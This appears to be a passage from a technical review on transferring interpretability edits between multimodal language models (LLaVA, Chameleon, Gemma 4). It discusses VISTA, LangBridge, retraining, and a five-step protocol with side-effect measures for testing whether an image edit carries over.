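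Any map fitted on activations from two models needs corresponding positions in each. When two language models process the same sentence, the last token is a natural match. LLaVA and Chameleon have no such match for a photograph, because much of the image's content reaches Chameleon's text through the end-of-image token. A map from a LLaVA patch to the Chameleon code for the same part of the picture could therefore fit well and still put an intervention at the wrong position. Researchers would first have to find the position that matters in each model.

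### Training image tokens to fit text features

Instead of translating between finished models, developers can train models to represent images in a form that existing tools can edit. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a method called VISTA. They join a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model and train only a linear projector between them. Their loss adds a second term to the usual one for predicting text:

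$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l\rVert_2^2$$

Here $e^l$ is an image token's vector at layer *l*, $\mathrm{SAE}_l$ is a sparse autoencoder that other researchers trained on text, and *M* is the set of the first five layers. The added term is small only if the autoencoder can rebuild the image token from text features. The projector therefore learns to produce tokens that can be rebuilt from these features, which already have labels.

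To measure readability, Kravets and colleagues checked whether at least one of the three strongest features at a layer matched something in the picture. With Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, the match rate averaged about three times its usual level. Without the added term, image tokens in Gemma came to resemble text only in late layers, as Venhoff and colleagues had found. Image tokens in Llama-3.1-8B never came to resemble text, so late alignment is not universal even among adapter-based models.

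The intervention test used 100 photographs. Kravets and colleagues tried to remove an object by subtracting its feature at the object's patches, or to replace it by adding another object's feature. A language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description gained false details, and 2 if it worked cleanly. The table gives average scores with ordinary training and with VISTA.

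| Image encoder | Language model | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| DINOv2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| I-JEPA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 1.08 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |
| CLIP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 |

VISTA helped a lot in both language models when the encoder was DINOv2, but with CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, it hardly helped and sometimes made the edits less effective. The paper's headline gains of 35% and 47% come from comparing VISTA on DINOv2 with earlier methods on CLIP, so they combine the effect of the method with that of the encoder.

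Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to where features activate. In Gemma-2-2B, the token that most activated an object's feature lay on the object 93% of the time with DINOv2 but 20% with CLIP. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 depends on the tokens at and around an object, so the strongest activation may not show which tokens the model uses. Even with DINOv2, 49 of 100 removals introduced false details. After a cat was removed from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there.

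The effect on ordinary performance varies. On GQA, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1% with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% with DINOv2 and Llama.

In VISTA, feature labels carry over between language models. The instruction "subtract the cat feature and add the dog feature" works in any model with a labelled autoencoder, although the vectors differ and each model needs its own projector.

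### Writing image tokens as mixtures of words

Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LangBridge*, make the connector itself portable. An ordinary projector outputs vectors of a fixed width, so it cannot be attached to a language model of another width. LangBridge outputs weights for 19,200 vocabulary entries that Qwen and Llama share, and uses these to combine the language model's input vectors $e_i$:

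$$p = W\,\mathrm{MLP}(v), \qquad z = \sum_{i=1}^{19{,}200} p_i\,e_i$$

Here *v* is the encoder's output for a patch and *z* is the resulting image token. To move the connector to another language model, one keeps the weights *p* and replaces each $e_i$ with the new model's. LangBridge learns from captions in the usual way, without a special loss.

A connector trained with Qwen2-0.5B worked in Llama3-8B about as well as a projector trained for Llama3-8B, scoring 64.1% on GQA compared with 63.2%. In the other direction, a connector trained with Llama3-8B and moved to Qwen2-7B matched Qwen2-7B's own projector on GQA (both 62.9%) but scored lower on MME (1874 compared with 1938). However, each combined system then went through full instruction training, so the results show that developers can reuse the caption-training stage, but not that the interface works in a new model without further training.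 Liao and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained connector, so we can't tell how much of the performance instruction training would have produced by itself.

The paper did not test interventions. In principle, one could lower the weight of "dog" and raise that of "elephant" the same way in every model, but this requires weights that describe the picture, which the formula does not guarantee. Llama3-8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so with unrestricted weights, 19,200 word vectors can probably be combined in many different ways to produce any given vector. The paper calls the weights, *p*, a probability distribution, which would restrict them, but the printed formula lacks the softmax needed to make them one.

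VISTA and LangBridge both depend on a projector that receives features from an image encoder. Those features already represent much of what the picture shows, so the projector only has to convert them into a form the language model can use. Gemma-4 12B's input projection receives only one patch of raw pixels at a time, so it could not map a patch of brown fur to "dog". Chameleon's lookup table has a similar limit, because the same code could represent a stripe on a zebra or on a shirt.

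A version of VISTA for Gemma-4 12B could apply the autoencoder loss after roughly the first 12 layers, once the model has encoded the image. The loss would then have to change the transformer's weights, and the autoencoder might no longer fit the text activations it was trained on. Updating both together may be possible, but it would lose VISTA's main advantage of reusing existing features with little compute.

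### Retraining the model to fit the intervention

Developers who control a model's weights can change the model to suit the intervention. The clearest example is Serra and colleagues' masked fine-tuning, which taught Chameleon and Emu3 to answer without the end-of-image token. Someone who wants to edit image patches in Chameleon, as is done in LLaVA, could first fine-tune it this way.

This strategy assumes that the model can learn the new route without losing other abilities. The masking experiment supports this assumption for captions and questions about photographs. It did not test edits to the image patches, so it is unknown whether the retrained Chameleon would respond to them as LLaVA does. If the model returned to its old route when the mask was removed, edits to the patches would work only with the mask in place.

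Retraining also changes the model being studied. A finding about the new route is weak evidence about the Chameleon that other people use, and each later version would need the same retraining. Retraining is therefore more useful to a developer who wants a controllable model than to a researcher who wants to explain an existing one.

### Testing an edit from LLaVA in Chameleon

Suppose that an edit in LLaVA changes the animal in a photograph from a dog to a cat by adding a direction at the dog's patches. To move it to Chameleon, one could collect photographs in which Chameleon correctly names the animal and divide them into separate sets for building the direction, choosing its settings and testing. The test would then have five steps:

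1. **Locate the carrier.** Measure at every position and layer whether photographs of the same animal have similar vectors. Serra and colleagues' results suggest the end-of-image token, from the early layers onward.
2. **Test necessity.** Stop the text from attending to that token. If Chameleon still names the animal, the information has another route.
3. **Test sufficiency.** Replace the token's vector for a dog photograph with the vector from a cat photograph, and check whether Chameleon writes "cat". A rise in the probability of "cat" relative to "dog" is not enough.
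4. **Apply the edit.** Add the average cat vector minus the average dog vector at the same token. Compare this with a random direction of equal length and with the same edit at other tokens.
5. **Measure side effects.** Check what else changes in the answer, and how the edit affects photographs without dogs.

In Chameleon, the last image token is a better control for the end-of-image token than random image tokens are. It receives a lot of attention but carries almost no information about the animal. Most random image tokens get little attention, so blocking or editing them would do little even if the end-of-image token were unimportant.

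Steps 3 and 4 can also give different results. Replacing the whole vector transfers everything the cat photograph contributed to it, while the edit changes only one direction. If replacement works and the edit fails, the position is right but the direction or strength of the edit is wrong. If both fail, researchers should return to the first step or try other layers.

For side effects, Sadeghi and Becker provide a useful measure. They compare the model's next-word probabilities without the edit, $p_0$, and with it, $p_T$, on a set *N* of neutral inputs:

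$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions are the same. Comparing all directions at the same *K* prevents one from scoring best only because it disturbs the model more. For the dog edit, *N* could contain photographs of streets and kitchens, but a small *K* on those photographs would not guarantee that the description still mentions a bicycle beside the dog.

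LLaVA has separate tokens for each part of the picture, so the LLaVA edit can change the dog on the left and leave the dog on the right alone. This may not be possible in Chameleon, where a single token carries information about the whole scene. Murphy and Brostow's test with two photographs side by side would show whether an edit in Chameleon can target just one animal.

The criterion for failure should be fixed before the final test. Let *s* be the success rate with the edit and *r* the rate with the random direction, in LLaVA (*L*) and Chameleon (*C*). The share of the effect that transfers is

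$$\rho = \frac{s_C - r_C}{s_L - r_L}$$

If the edit succeeds in 80% of cases in LLaVA and 50% in Chameleon, and random directions succeed in 5% in both, then ρ = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. Sadeghi and Becker treated 0.8 or more as strong transfer and less than 0.5 as weak, so this result would be inconclusive, as were nine of their twelve comparisons. Anyone deciding whether to use an edit should therefore choose a single cut-off and a limit on *K*. The test set must also be large enough, since with 200 photographs a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

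### The Gemma 4 family as a test bed

LLaVA and Chameleon differ in so many ways that if a finding failed to transfer between them, we couldn't tell which difference caused the failure. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models allow a closer comparison, because the 12B model has no image encoder and its siblings have one. Models with an encoder usually also start from a text-only language model, but these siblings appear to have learned from images during pre-training, with the encoder frozen. They could therefore help separate the effects of the two features.

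The same five steps would work here. Every model should get the image and the question in the same order, because the order determines whether the question tokens can attend to the image. The search should include the positions after the image, where the answer forms. In the 12B model, the search should also account for the layers that act as an encoder. Giving all the models a similar number of image tokens would remove another difference between them.

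Several confounds would remain:

- The models differ in size, depth and width, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses only some of its parameters for each token.
- The siblings' encoder is pretrained, so the comparison can't separate having an encoder from the extra image training that it brings.
- The 12B model divides pictures into patches in its own way, which affects how much of an object one token covers.
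- The training data or later fine-tuning may differ between sizes in ways that Google has not described.

Testing at least two siblings with encoders would help with the first of these. If an edit transfers as poorly between the two siblings as from either one to the 12B model, the missing encoder is probably not the main obstacle. If it transfers well between the siblings and fails only in the 12B model, the encoder or its pretraining is a more likely cause. The matched models in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* would allow a cleaner test if their weights were available, since both groups were trained on the same data.

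### Separate studies or general mechanisms

The case for studying each architecture separately is that the right edit depends on the architecture's details. Attention carries image content to the text in every transformer that puts both in one sequence, but knowing this barely helps a researcher choose which token to change. Details taken from another architecture can also mislead. Someone who edited the image patches showing a dog in Chameleon's late layers might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model can't be edited this way. If automated searches come to need little compute, there will be even less reason to rely on results from an older model.

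A study of one model can become outdated when its developer releases the next. It also can't show which design choice produced a mechanism, so it gives little guidance about new designs. Models may share more structure than the different locations of their mechanisms suggest. Murphy and Brostow found that the directions associated with words were arranged similarly across 23 language models from five families. The average CKA was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. A general finding of this kind can greatly shorten the search for a mechanism in a new model, but it can't replace that search.

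The more harm an intervention's failure would do, the more separate testing it warrants in each new model. If an edit that improves captions loses some accuracy in a new model, ordinary benchmarks would probably reveal it. An edit meant to prevent harmful answers could appear to work on familiar requests but fail on rarer ones, so it needs the full set of tests in every new model, however well it worked in the last.
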